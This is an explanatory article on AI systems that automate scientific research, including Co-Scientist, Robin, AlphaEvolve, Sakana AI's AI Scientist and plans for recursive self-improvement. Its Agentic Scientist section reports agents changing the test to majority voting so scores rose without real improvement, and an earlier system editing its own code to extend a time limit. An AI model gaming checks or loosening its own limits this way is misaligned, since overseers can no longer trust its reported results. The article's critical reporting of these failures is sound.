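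A second round was closer to a test of discovery. The team told Co-Scientist to propose only drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML, and gave it no expert feedback. Experts picked three drugs from the top of the list, and one, KIRA6, worked. It blocks a protein called IRE1α, which other researchers had already explored as a target in AML, but not with this drug, as noted in Co-Scientist's own novelty review.

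The detailed figures for KIRA6 are less encouraging than "one in three" suggests. The concentration that halved survival was 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia line, KG-1a, and 180 in the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues regard this 18-fold difference as a possible treatment window. In a second line, NOMO-1, the concentration was 144. In the other two it was 870 and 1,750, so KIRA6 would have harmed the control cells at doses well below those needed to kill these cancer cells. KIRA6 might help against one kind of AML but not others. The two drugs that failed had little effect on MOLM-13, which was also the line that KIRA6 affected least.

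The team also tested seven drug combinations on two of the cell lines. In one line, most combinations had a stronger effect than the drugs' separate effects would predict. In the other, the results were mixed, and some drugs worked against each other.

| Test in AML cells | What people chose from | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs, earlier evidence allowed | 30 top-ranked ideas | 5 drugs | 3 worked, 2 did little |
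| Existing drugs, no earlier evidence in AML | Top of a ranked list | 3 drugs | 1 worked, in some cell lines |
| Combinations | Co-Scientist's proposals | 7 combinations | Mostly synergistic in one line, mixed in the other |

Oncologists selected the eight single drugs, so the four successes are less remarkable than they would be in a random search. The paper doesn't report what the same oncologists would have found by choosing from the 2,300 drugs without help. The claim that the system saved time may be stronger. For one of the AML studies, an expert spent less than an hour writing the prompt and about three hours reviewing the output. The scientists involved said the work would otherwise have taken days or weeks.

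Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish but fail in patients. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiments as a quick reality check before more expensive studies.

### Liver fibrosis

The liver test did compare Co-Scientist with a human expert. Gary Peltz, a professor at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Co-Scientist proposed three proteins that control which genes are active as targets, and drugs against them. Peltz picked two other drugs based on his own reading and experience. The researchers tested the drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells, but neither of Peltz's drugs worked. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States as a cancer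 drug.

It is striking that two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked and neither of the other two did, but five drugs is a small sample. If exactly two of the five were going to work regardless of who suggested them, there would be a 30% chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three. Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* that the laboratory tested 14 drugs in all.

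Peltz had done part of the thinking before Co-Scientist started. He told PsyPost, in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that the paper's data came from a single, carefully prepared prompt, which specified the research area (the control of gene activity in liver fibrosis) and the experimental method. Choosing that area was a scientific decision, and probably an important one. Co-Scientist then did better than Peltz at the narrower task of picking targets within it.

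### The antibiotic-resistance puzzle

In the best-known test, almost nobody outside one research group knew the answer. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which sit in the chromosomes of bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own shell, but to get into a new cell it needs the tail of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Each tail fits only certain bacteria, so the puzzle was how cf-PICIs had reached so many species.

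The group had found that cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages, each of which gives them access to a different set of hosts. The group had been thinking about the topic for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the result was unpublished because of a pending patent, so Co-Scientist couldn't have read it. The group gave the system its research question, introduction and reference list. Two days later Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses, and the top-ranked one matched the unpublished result. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had accessed his computer, and it had not.

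Critics soon objected that the system had been able to piece the answer together from earlier work. The online discussion *sparks of original thought* points out that the group had already published related research and supplied it to Co-Scientist. In a 2023 paper, the group had shown that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. It believed at the time that they could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell, but later discovered that they could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. A reader of the 2023 paper who did not assume that limit would already have had most of the answer.

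Penadés accepts that the pieces had all been published, but says they were scattered and the system put them together. His group had the same pieces and took years. He also says that the other four hypotheses made sense, and that his group began to investigate one it had never thought of. Penadés and colleagues (2025) also report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

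That reply is reasonable but limited. Scientists often make discoveries by combining facts that others have published, and a system that did this reliably would be useful. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, but she called the Google study more of a showcase.

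A more serious problem is that the introduction and references came from scientists who already knew the answer and would naturally cite the work that turned out to matter. A scientist starting on an unsolved problem has no such list. The result shows that Co-Scientist can find the connection in a well-chosen set of papers, which is easier than finding it in the whole microbiology literature. The Imperial group would also still have had to do the experiments, because in 2024 nobody could have told from the ranked list alone that the first hypothesis was true.

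The fairest test would be to record the system's hypotheses on many open questions and see years later how many were right. So far the evidence comes from a few chosen cases, and Peltz, Penadés and Costa all co-wrote Google's paper. Other scientists can now begin to try the system. In May Google DeepMind announced an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. It said that individual researchers would start to get access within weeks and that companies such as the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo had been previewing a business version. It has since offered some independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money for laboratory tests. The full source code remains private, though the paper includes the system's prompts and an outline of how it works.

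### Robin

On the same day as the Co-Scientist paper, Nature published a paper on Robin, a similar system from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiments. FutureHouse didn't train its own model for Robin. Nature Asia (2026) reports that Robin runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

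*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Nature paper, describes a search for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. People supplied the name of the disease. The system, Robin, read 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and used a language model to rank an experiment for each. The top-ranked experiment was to look for drugs that help a layer of cells at the back of the eye swallow and clear away debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and ranked 30 existing drugs.

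The researchers tested the top five, using fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had proposed for the cells to swallow, because the beads were easier to get. Robin's analysis showed that a compound called Y-27632 made the cells swallow more beads, and Robin proposed a follow-up experiment on which genes the compound switched on. After a second round of proposals, the researchers tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan that acts on the same protein as Y-27632.

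Robin calculated that ripasudil had increased the clearing 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, while a human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold. Both analyses showed that the drug works, but a drug company might treat a large effect very differently from a modest one. In this kind of experiment, the analyst has to decide which of the many thousands of measured particles count as single, living cells, and different choices can give different answers. Robin can repeat an analysis ten times and combine the results, which evens out random variation but won't correct a mistake that all ten runs make. Its analyses also relied heavily on prompts written by experts in the field.

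| Step | Co-Scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Scientist | Scientist, who names a disease |
| Propose hypotheses and experiments | System | System |
| Decide what to test | Scientist, from a ranked list | Scientist, from a ranked list |
| Do the experiment | Laboratory staff | Laboratory staff, who may change the design |
| Analyse the data | Scientist | System, with an expert's prompt |
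| Propose the next round | System, if the scientist asks for another run | System, until the scientist is satisfied |

FutureHouse toned down its claims between the two versions of the paper. The 2025 abstract said that Robin could fully automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and had found a novel treatment. The abstract of the published version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), says that Robin fully automates hypothesis generation and data analysis, and that it found promising candidates. The newer wording fits the work better, since nobody had given the drugs to a patient with the disease. The published paper also adds a second drug, KL001, and FutureHouse's update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) mentions validation in primary human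 cells, which come directly from human tissue.

Robin's discovery also had clear precedents in the literature. One paper that it read had already shown that Y-27632 helps weak cells of this type to clear debris. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, told The Scientist in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that people were calling the idea obvious in retrospect, and that this was great because it meant they believed it. How obvious the idea was matters for judging what these systems can do, because an agent that finds overlooked connections will be most useful in fields with a large literature and many existing drugs, and much less useful where nobody has yet published the findings it would need to connect.

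### AlphaEvolve

Google's other approach does not involve scientists during the search. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for better algorithms. People give it a problem in the form of a program and a way to score any solution. Gemini models write many variations, the system runs and scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next generation. This cycle can repeat unattended for as long as there is funding for the computation.

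AlphaEvolve doesn't need a tournament of opinions because it scores each program by running it, for example by timing how fast the program multiplies large tables of numbers. Its weakness is that somebody has to be able to define the score. *Conjecture Machines* points out that in materials science, AlphaEvolve's best candidates are only leads, and a chemist still has to make and measure the catalyst.

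AlphaEvolve's uses have grown since 2025. According to the July essay, it has helped design Google's next generation of AI chips, helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and improved the analysis of genetic data. A separate agent, Aletheia, works on mathematical proofs. One part of it writes a proof, and another looks for flaws and sends the proof back. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge, the best result of any entrant.

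Google has applied the same idea to the programs scientists use to analyse data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, published as a preprint in September 2025 and later in Nature, describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score on a chosen measure. The system keeps a branching record of its attempts, so it can return to an earlier version when a line of changes stops raising the score. It found 40 methods for combining data from single cells that beat the best human-written ones on a public leaderboard, and 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

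This system covers much of the "build", "run" and "analyse" phases of Epoch AI's scheme. People still decide whether hospital admissions are worth forecasting and what counts as a good forecast. Those decisions take little time compared with writing the software, but a badly chosen measure would misdirect the search, and the system would have no basis for detecting the error.

### Google's research on its own AI

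Some of AlphaEvolve's programs make Google's AI cheaper to build. The 2025 white paper on the system reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so these improvements are a small example of an AI system helping to produce its successor.

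The white paper calls such gains moderate and says that each turn of the loop takes months. If every round cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 rounds, or more than twenty years at three rounds a year. A better model might find larger savings, which would speed up the loop. But AlphaEvolve works only on parts of the process that a program can score. It doesn't decide what kind of model Google should train next, and faster calculations reduce the cost of training a model without making it more capable.

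Gottweis and colleagues also use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" about Co-Scientist, but in a much more limited sense than usual. They mean that hypotheses get higher ratings as a run goes on, because the Meta-review agent adds advice to the other agents' instructions. The underlying Gemini model does not change during the run.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described the stronger kind of self-improvement as a goal that laboratories share but have not reached. On a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said it remained to be seen whether the loop could close without a human in it. He expected coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the results, to be easier to automate than the natural sciences. He also gave about a 50 per cent chance that AI would have all of a human's cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

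That forecast is about AI in general, not a target for a Google product. Neither the Nature paper nor the May announcement gives a date comparable to OpenAI's March 2028 target, either for automating Google's AI research or for letting Co-Scientist work alone. Gottweis and colleagues expect that connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories could one day create a system that proposes hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results by itself, but the only timing they give is "in the fullness of time".

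## Sakana AI's system for the whole research cycle

Sakana AI, which David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded in Tokyo in 2023, aims to automate every step of a research project. Its system, The AI Scientist, takes a broad topic in machine learning and returns a finished paper and a review of it. Unlike Google's Co-Scientist, it runs its own experiments, because experiments in machine learning are usually computer programs.

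The system has gone through three versions. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the original, which could only modify code that people had written for it. The second version wrote its own code, and in 2025 one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes both versions. In October 2026 Sakana AI released the current version, The Agentic Scientist, which hands most of the work to coding agents from other companies.

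### Why machine learning came first

Automating only the ideas would give people more experiments to program. In machine learning, a computer can also write and run those programs cheaply. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (the same paper with its full supplement) that the first version of the system worked through about fifty ideas in 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs. A finished paper cost about 10 to 15 dollars, so a lab can afford for most of the papers to be useless.

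The saving disappears if a researcher has to spend a day on each paper to find the good ones. Lu and colleagues call judging the papers at scale a central challenge and built a second system, the Automated Reviewer, to do it. Much of the evidence for The AI Scientist depends on this reviewer.

Jeff Clune, who helped design the system at the University of British Columbia, would like to go further and have communities of AI agents build on one another's discoveries (UBC Computer Science, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026).

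### Ideas and templates

The AI Scientist keeps an archive of ideas, which a language model reads before proposing a new one. Each proposal has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and ratings from 1 to 10 for interest, feasibility and novelty. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.

Yamada and colleagues list the ideas from a run on *grokking*, in which a neural network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after memorising its training examples. The eighth idea was to train the network on sums with small numbers first and large numbers later, which is close to the text-ordering experiment. The model was told to be "cautious and realistic" in its ratings, but it gave nine of its first eleven ideas 9 out of 10 for interest. All eleven were also labelled "novel". Such similar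 ratings can't help much in choosing between ideas.

In the *template-based* version, a person supplies a small working program, such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, using a coding assistant called Aider to change the program. If an experiment crashes, Aider reads the error message and tries again, up to four times.

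The *template-free* version first drafts something like a paper's abstract, searching the literature as it does so, and then writes the program from scratch. It can work on a much wider range of topics, but more can go wrong, so it tries many versions of each experiment.

### Searching a tree of experiments

The template-free version arranges these attempts in a tree. Each node is one program with its results, and each branch from it is an attempt to repair or improve that program. The search has four stages, which the text-ordering experiment can illustrate.

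In the preliminary investigation, the system only has to produce a script that trains a small model on sorted text without crashing. It then tunes settings such as the learning rate until training is stable on at least two datasets. In the main research stage, it tests the idea itself, perhaps with several ways of measuring how difficult a passage is. Finally, it runs *ablations*, experiments that remove one component at a time. For example, if the result stays the same when the difficulty score ignores rare words, rare words were not the reason for it.

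At each node, a model writes a plan and code, and the system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, the system graphs the results and shows the graphs to a model that can read images. The node is also marked as buggy if a graph has a missing legend or a misleading axis. The system then extends several nodes at the same time, repairing some buggy ones and building on the working ones that OpenAI's GPT-4o rates most promising. At the end of each stage, a model chooses the best node as the starting point for the next. For the workshop papers, the search was limited to 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, and each node could run for up to an hour.

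Picking the best of many attempts can make a chance result look like an improvement. If sorting the text has no effect and results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the best of twelve variants will still look about 1.6 per cent better than average. The system can guard against this by repeating an experiment with different seeds and reporting the mean and the spread. But when the model checks each experiment for problems, its prompt instructs it never to criticise "the lack of statistical rigor", because a later step will deal with it.

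When the experiments are over, a model writes the paper from the system's notes and graphs. It searches for related work over 20 rounds and has to justify each citation. The whole process takes from a few hours to about 15 hours.

### Three papers at a workshop

Sakana AI and its university partners tested the template-free version by submitting papers to human reviewers at a workshop of ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results and failures in deep learning. Its organisers agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system but not which ones.

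The system wrote all three submissions without human edits, but people chose at every stage which of its outputs to continue with. The figures come from Yamada and colleagues.

| Submitted paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | Scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the bar |
| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
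| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the three papers without this selection, but among many others and at a higher total cost. The system therefore deserves the credit for writing them. But they present the test as an example of automating research from end to end, and deciding which of 24 drafts is worth submitting is part of research. The people who chose looked at whether the idea suited the workshop and whether the code really tested the hypothesis, both of which take some expertise to judge. For the pest-detection paper, people also found the dataset and rewrote the prompt to favour practical topics.

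The successful paper received an average reviewer score of 6.33, which put it in the top 45 per cent of submissions, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as agreed before the test, because the field had no standards yet for publishing AI-generated papers.

The workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, against 32 per cent for the main conference. About two of every three average workshop submissions would therefore be accepted, and one of the system's three papers was. Three papers are too few to show that the system was worse than the human authors, but the result gives no reason to think it was better. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

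Peer review also missed serious faults in the accepted paper. The paper tested a training penalty meant to help a network combine familiar pieces in new ways, and reported that the penalty did not help. When the team examined the code, they found that about 57 per cent of the test problems also appeared in the training data. A network could have answered those from memory, which would have made any improvement in generalisation harder to detect. The paper also credited the wrong people with inventing the type of network it used, and described the penalty so unclearly that one reviewer placed it in the wrong part of the network.

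The reviewers saw only the finished paper, as is normal. Their scores show that it was a plausible and fairly interesting workshop paper, but not that its result was correct.

### How good is the Automated Reviewer?

The Automated Reviewer also receives only the finished paper. OpenAI's o4-mini reads the text and writes five separate reviews, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. The same model then takes the role of area chair and combines the five reviews into scores and a decision.

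Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's actual decisions. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini might have seen in training, and a further set from 2025, after the model's *knowledge cutoff* (the date its training data ends). For a human comparison, they used a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which two independent committees judged the same papers.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
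|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of accepted papers that a judge accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer got 83 per cent of the accepted papers and 48 per cent of the rejected ones right. The human committee's rates were the reverse. Both have a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent, but the Automated Reviewer erred towards accepting papers and the committee towards rejecting them.

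Sakana AI concludes that its Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". But when a system can write thousands of papers, accepting bad ones is a more serious mistake than rejecting good ones. Suppose the system writes 1,000 papers and 50 deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 42 of the 50 good papers and about 494 of the 950 bad ones. A human committee would accept only about 24 of the good papers, but also only about 162 of the bad ones. On average, a reader would have to go through nearly 13 of the Automated Reviewer's accepted papers to find a good one, compared with fewer than 8 of the committee's.

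Much of this leniency comes from the instructions. When Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject papers if it was uncertain, it accepted only 18 per cent of the papers that had been rejected, about the same as human reviewers, but it also turned away 41 per cent of those that had been accepted. They saw no meaningful improvement overall and kept the original prompt. That was reasonable if accepting a bad paper is as bad as rejecting a good one, but a stricter prompt would suit a filter for machine-written papers better.

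The human comparison is also rough. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of papers came from different conferences. In the ICLR data, the accepted papers were final versions, which their authors had been able to improve after review, while the rejected papers were original submissions. This may have made accepted and rejected papers easier to tell apart.

The Automated Reviewer's verdicts also depend on the standard a paper has to meet. With its usual prompt, it rated all three workshop submissions below the bar. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it rated one above the bar, the same paper the human reviewers had liked. Agreement on three papers is weak evidence that the adjustment would work on other papers.

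### Do newer models write better papers?

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist had written with different language models, from GPT-4 to models released in 2025. Papers from newer models scored higher, and a straight-line fit to release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.517). Sakana AI calls this a "clear scaling law" and expects much better papers from future models.

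A lenient reviewer would not create such a trend by itself. If it gave every paper an extra point, newer models would still be ahead by the same amount. But leniency does weaken the claim that recent papers are close to workshop standard, which depends on how high the scores are, not only on whether they rise.

The trend itself would be misleading if the reviewer overrated papers from newer models more than those from older ones. This is quite possible, because newer models write better prose and the reviewer is given only the text. Lu and colleagues validated the reviewer on papers by people, and people who write carefully often run careful experiments too. But a language model can write a polished account of a broken experiment. For example, the overlap in the workshop paper's data was visible only in the code.

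So the result shows that newer models write papers that the reviewer scores higher. Better research probably explains part of this, since newer models are clearly better at programming, but *R*² can't distinguish better research from better writing. Human experts could, by checking the code behind a sample of each model's papers and counting how many of the main results hold up.

Lu and colleagues also found that scores rose when the system could try more experiments for each paper, from 4 up to 32, but the gain was less than one point on a ten-point scale. Each value is based on only six papers, which covered three ideas and were each reviewed five times.

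### What outsiders found

Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the first version in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025). They noted that the most enthusiastic online commentators had never run the system and were relying on what Sakana AI said about it. According to the online course *AI Scientist v2*, they found that 42 per cent of experiments failed because of coding errors and that the system often labelled established ideas as new.

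Sakana AI's own figures suggest that this failure rate was not unusual. The first version turned 81 of 154 ideas (53 per cent) into complete papers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models that Yamada and colleagues tried, and 28 per cent with GPT-4o. Some of the complete papers also contained errors. One described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" although lower numbers were better, and named a type of GPU that the system had not used.

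Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults that a reader of the finished paper could not detect. They tested the second version of Sakana's system and another research system, Agent Laboratory, for leaked test data, selective reporting and poor choices of benchmark. About 80 per cent of the time, for example, Agent Laboratory picked from whichever four benchmarks came first in the list. A benchmark's position in the list has no bearing on whether it suits the hypothesis, and readers would not be able to see the problem in a paper that reports only the chosen benchmarks.

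*The Little Scientist* (2026) objects to using a language model as the judge because it shares the biases of the model that wrote the paper being judged. In the Nature version, the ideas came from o3 and the reviews from o4-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day. But Claude wrote the code, so the overlap was only partial.

Later versions dealt with some of these faults. The second version no longer needed a template, and its tree search gave it many more chances to repair failed code. It also searched the literature while it formed ideas, although Yamada and colleagues report that it may still fail to notice when somebody has already explored an idea. The Agentic Scientist adds controlled comparisons and an audit of each paper's claims. It is weaker than the second version at checking novelty, because its only dedicated literature search is for the writing stage, though its agents often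 search the web on their own.

### The Agentic Scientist

In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) argue that research agents, when left alone, tend to make one small change after another to raise a score, which is closer to adjusting settings than to research. Their new system is designed to make each experiment test a stated hypothesis.

A project begins with a task specification, which contains a starting program, a program that scores any attempt, and a set of rules. A person can write the specification or ask an agent to draft it from a short description. The agent's drafts work for simple tasks but may fail on larger ones.

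A controller then runs several *workers* in parallel, each in its own workspace. Each worker uses a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. In each cycle, an ideation agent first reads the earlier results, but it may not run or change anything. It must write a hypothesis that could prove false, a plan, and a *rubric*, a list of requirements that the experiment must meet. For the text-ordering experiment, one requirement might be that the sorted and shuffled runs get the same amount of computation. An execution agent then writes the code, runs it and gathers evidence for each requirement. At the end of the cycle, the worker shares its conclusions with the others.

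The controller treats the rubric and the score separately. An experiment counts as complete only if it meets every requirement in the rubric, but a program can become the worker's best so far if the scoring program accepts it as correct and gives it a higher score. A program that breaks a rubric requirement could therefore still become the starting point for later work.

After the search, other agents study the best program. They propose ablations that each change one thing, and can repeat them with several seeds. The writing agent must link each claim in the paper to the data behind it, and an independent agent checks for overstated claims. These steps directly address the faults in the earlier papers, at least where those faults are visible in the data.

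### What it discovered

Two of the projects that ran without human steering show the kind of idea the system can find. One began with Doc-to-LoRA, a method by Sakana AI researchers that turns a document into a small set of changes to a language model's weights, so the model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. The method splits a long document into chunks and merges the changes from each, but the merged facts interfere with one another. The agents received the original paper and its code.

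Redesigning the network or its training never raised accuracy above 51.7 per cent on a test in which the model had to recall one of up to four numbers hidden in a long text. The system then used the question to determine which chunk's changes to use, and accuracy rose to 90.8 per cent. Two further changes raised it to 98.0 per cent. One of them kept each hidden sentence in a single chunk, which suits this artificial test particularly well, and Lange and colleagues say the method still needs testing on other tasks. The diagnosis may be more useful than the score, because it showed that the problem lay in choosing between the chunks.

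In the other project, the system designed an optimiser, a program that searches for good solutions using only each attempt's score. Lange and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks that had not been used to design it, and it matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard method, on five. They have since added it to a public software library.

A third project was closer to ordinary engineering. The system combined techniques that other researchers had published to improve a program that trains a small language model to solve mathematics problems, raising the model's accuracy on unseen problems from 47.8 to as much as 68.0 per cent. That is useful, but the new design was supposed to go beyond this kind of score improvement.

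### How far people steered the ALIFE paper

Sakana AI also used an early version of the system as an assistant on a paper for ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Neural networks normally learn by *backpropagation*, which works backwards through the network to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error. The paper studied Error Diffusion, an older, biologically inspired method that instead sends one shared error signal through the whole network.

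People chose this topic, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. One rubric banned hidden backpropagation, which a coding agent could easily have used to get a higher score. Within these limits, the system found a way to make Error Diffusion sort images into many classes instead of two. The method reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7 per cent on small colour photographs. People then moved it to simulated robots and a computer game and added another rule, and the system adapted the method.

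They also checked the results before submission. They added statistical tests and changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say it performs "on par". They removed several citations that did not support the text and added the original source for Error Diffusion, which the system had left out.

The paper received a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted it as a talk. Before submission, people inserted 664 words and deleted 405, equal to 17.5 and 10.7 per cent of the system's draft. Lange and colleagues describe these edits as limited. After the reviews, people inserted another 1,329 words and deleted 630. But word counts miss most of what people contributed, because choosing the topic and banning hidden backpropagation would hardly affect them.

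The two acceptances don't show how much better the system has become at working alone. The 2025 workshop paper came from a large pool and had no human edits. The 2026 paper reached a better venue, the ALIFE conference, but people guided it from beginning to end.

### Stronger models or a better workflow?

Lange and colleagues ran 70 projects to see what makes the system work well. They used five research tasks and 14 combinations of a language model with a *harness*, the software that turns the model into a coding agent. Each project went through 20 rounds of ideas and produced a paper.

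The choice of model affected the Automated Reviewer's scores more than the choice of harness did. Newer models generally scored higher, and this trend was clearer among Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. Changing the harness for a given model made little difference, and no harness was best with every model. OpenCode, for example, came last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Claude Opus 5. Models did not consistently score higher with their own company's harness.

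These scores still came from o4-mini, a model from April 2025, though much stronger models now wrote the papers. But this time the scores could be compared with measured performance. Across the 70 projects, papers that reported better performance tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.44. This is evidence that the scores reflect results as well as style. The link is modest, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and one of the five tasks showed almost no association.

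The evidence for Sakana AI's workflow is more mixed. On the mathematics-training task, two workers matched the best result of a single worker in less than half the time, but four workers did no better than two. Workers that shared what they had learned improved faster than those that did not, but their final best scores were only slightly higher. That difference was not statistically significant, though only a large effect would have been clear with three runs per setting.

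Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable research depends on the workflow as well as the model. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that some parts of the workflow save time. None of the experiments compared the workflow with a single coding agent given the same task and budget. That comparison would most directly test whether a system like this adds much to a strong general model.

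The workflow's main purpose is to make results trustworthy, but it failed to do so in two of three runs with Kimi K3, when the agent changed how the test worked. The agent let the model answer each problem several times and took the majority vote, instead of judging it on one answer. This raised the score without improving the training. The task was to find a better training method, but its description didn't require the test to stay the same, so no rubric covered the change. The programs passed the automatic checks, and people found the change only when they inspected the code. The first AI Scientist had similarly edited its own code to extend a time limit.

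Agents also changed the test in some runs with separate workers, not only in runs with a single agent. People can add a rule to the rubric after each trick appears, but the rubric can't protect against problems nobody has thought of. Lange and colleagues therefore say that people must still check results that pass.

### The RSI Lab

In June 2026, between the Nature paper and The Agentic Scientist, Sakana AI set up the RSI Lab to work on recursive self-improvement. Its plan has four phases. The company will first build "agent-native" models, designed from the start to act rather than chat. These models will then power The AI Scientist as it does research on its own. In the third phase, called recursive self-improvement, agents will write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. Finally, the company hopes, the methods will become cheap enough for countries and institutions without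 huge data centres to build their own AI.

The last phase explains much of Sakana AI's strategy. The company can't match the largest American and Chinese companies in computing power, so it aims to get more improvement from each experiment. Its best example is ShinkaEvolve, a program-search system similar to Google's AlphaEvolve. Sakana AI says ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 attempts on problems where other methods need far more. But if each attempt involves training a large model, even 150 could cost more than a small company can afford.

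Another of its examples fits the argument less well. Sakana AI's ALE-Agent beat 804 human entrants in a programming contest, and the company's announcement says it did so by learning from failures, "not by burning more inference" (test-time compute). But earlier on the same page, the company says the agent relied on "massive inference-time scaling".

Sakana AI has already built small pieces of a self-improving system. In 2025 its Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, raised its score on a software engineering test by 30 percentage points, but it changed only the program around a language model, not the model itself. The Agentic Scientist's work on training methods comes closer to the third phase, but it improved small models, not the ones that run its agents. Those still come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and Sakana AI has no means of retraining these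 companies' large models from scratch.

The announcement gives no dates for the four phases, whereas OpenAI has set a month for its automated researcher. Sakana AI came closest to giving a date at a symposium in Tokyo in October 2026, where it said it would begin training its own language models. Sakana AI (2026) plans to release the first, a small model provisionally named Sawara Small, in spring 2027 if all goes well.

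## Anthropic and other labs that aim to automate AI research

Like OpenAI, other labs want to use AI to improve AI. Google's AlphaEvolve has made Gemini slightly cheaper to train, and Sakana AI's RSI Lab hopes that agents will one day rewrite the models they run on. Anthropic uses its Claude models to write most of its code and has published experiments in which Claude does safety research. Its safety policy treats the automation of AI research as a danger to watch for.

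Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), traces the company's work from 2021, when people wrote all the code, to the present, when agents delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage on the timeline, when Claude builds and trains its own successors, is dated "20XX?". Favaro and Clark call this stage possible but not inevitable. On present evidence, they expect AI to do most of the development while people still choose the directions and judge the results.

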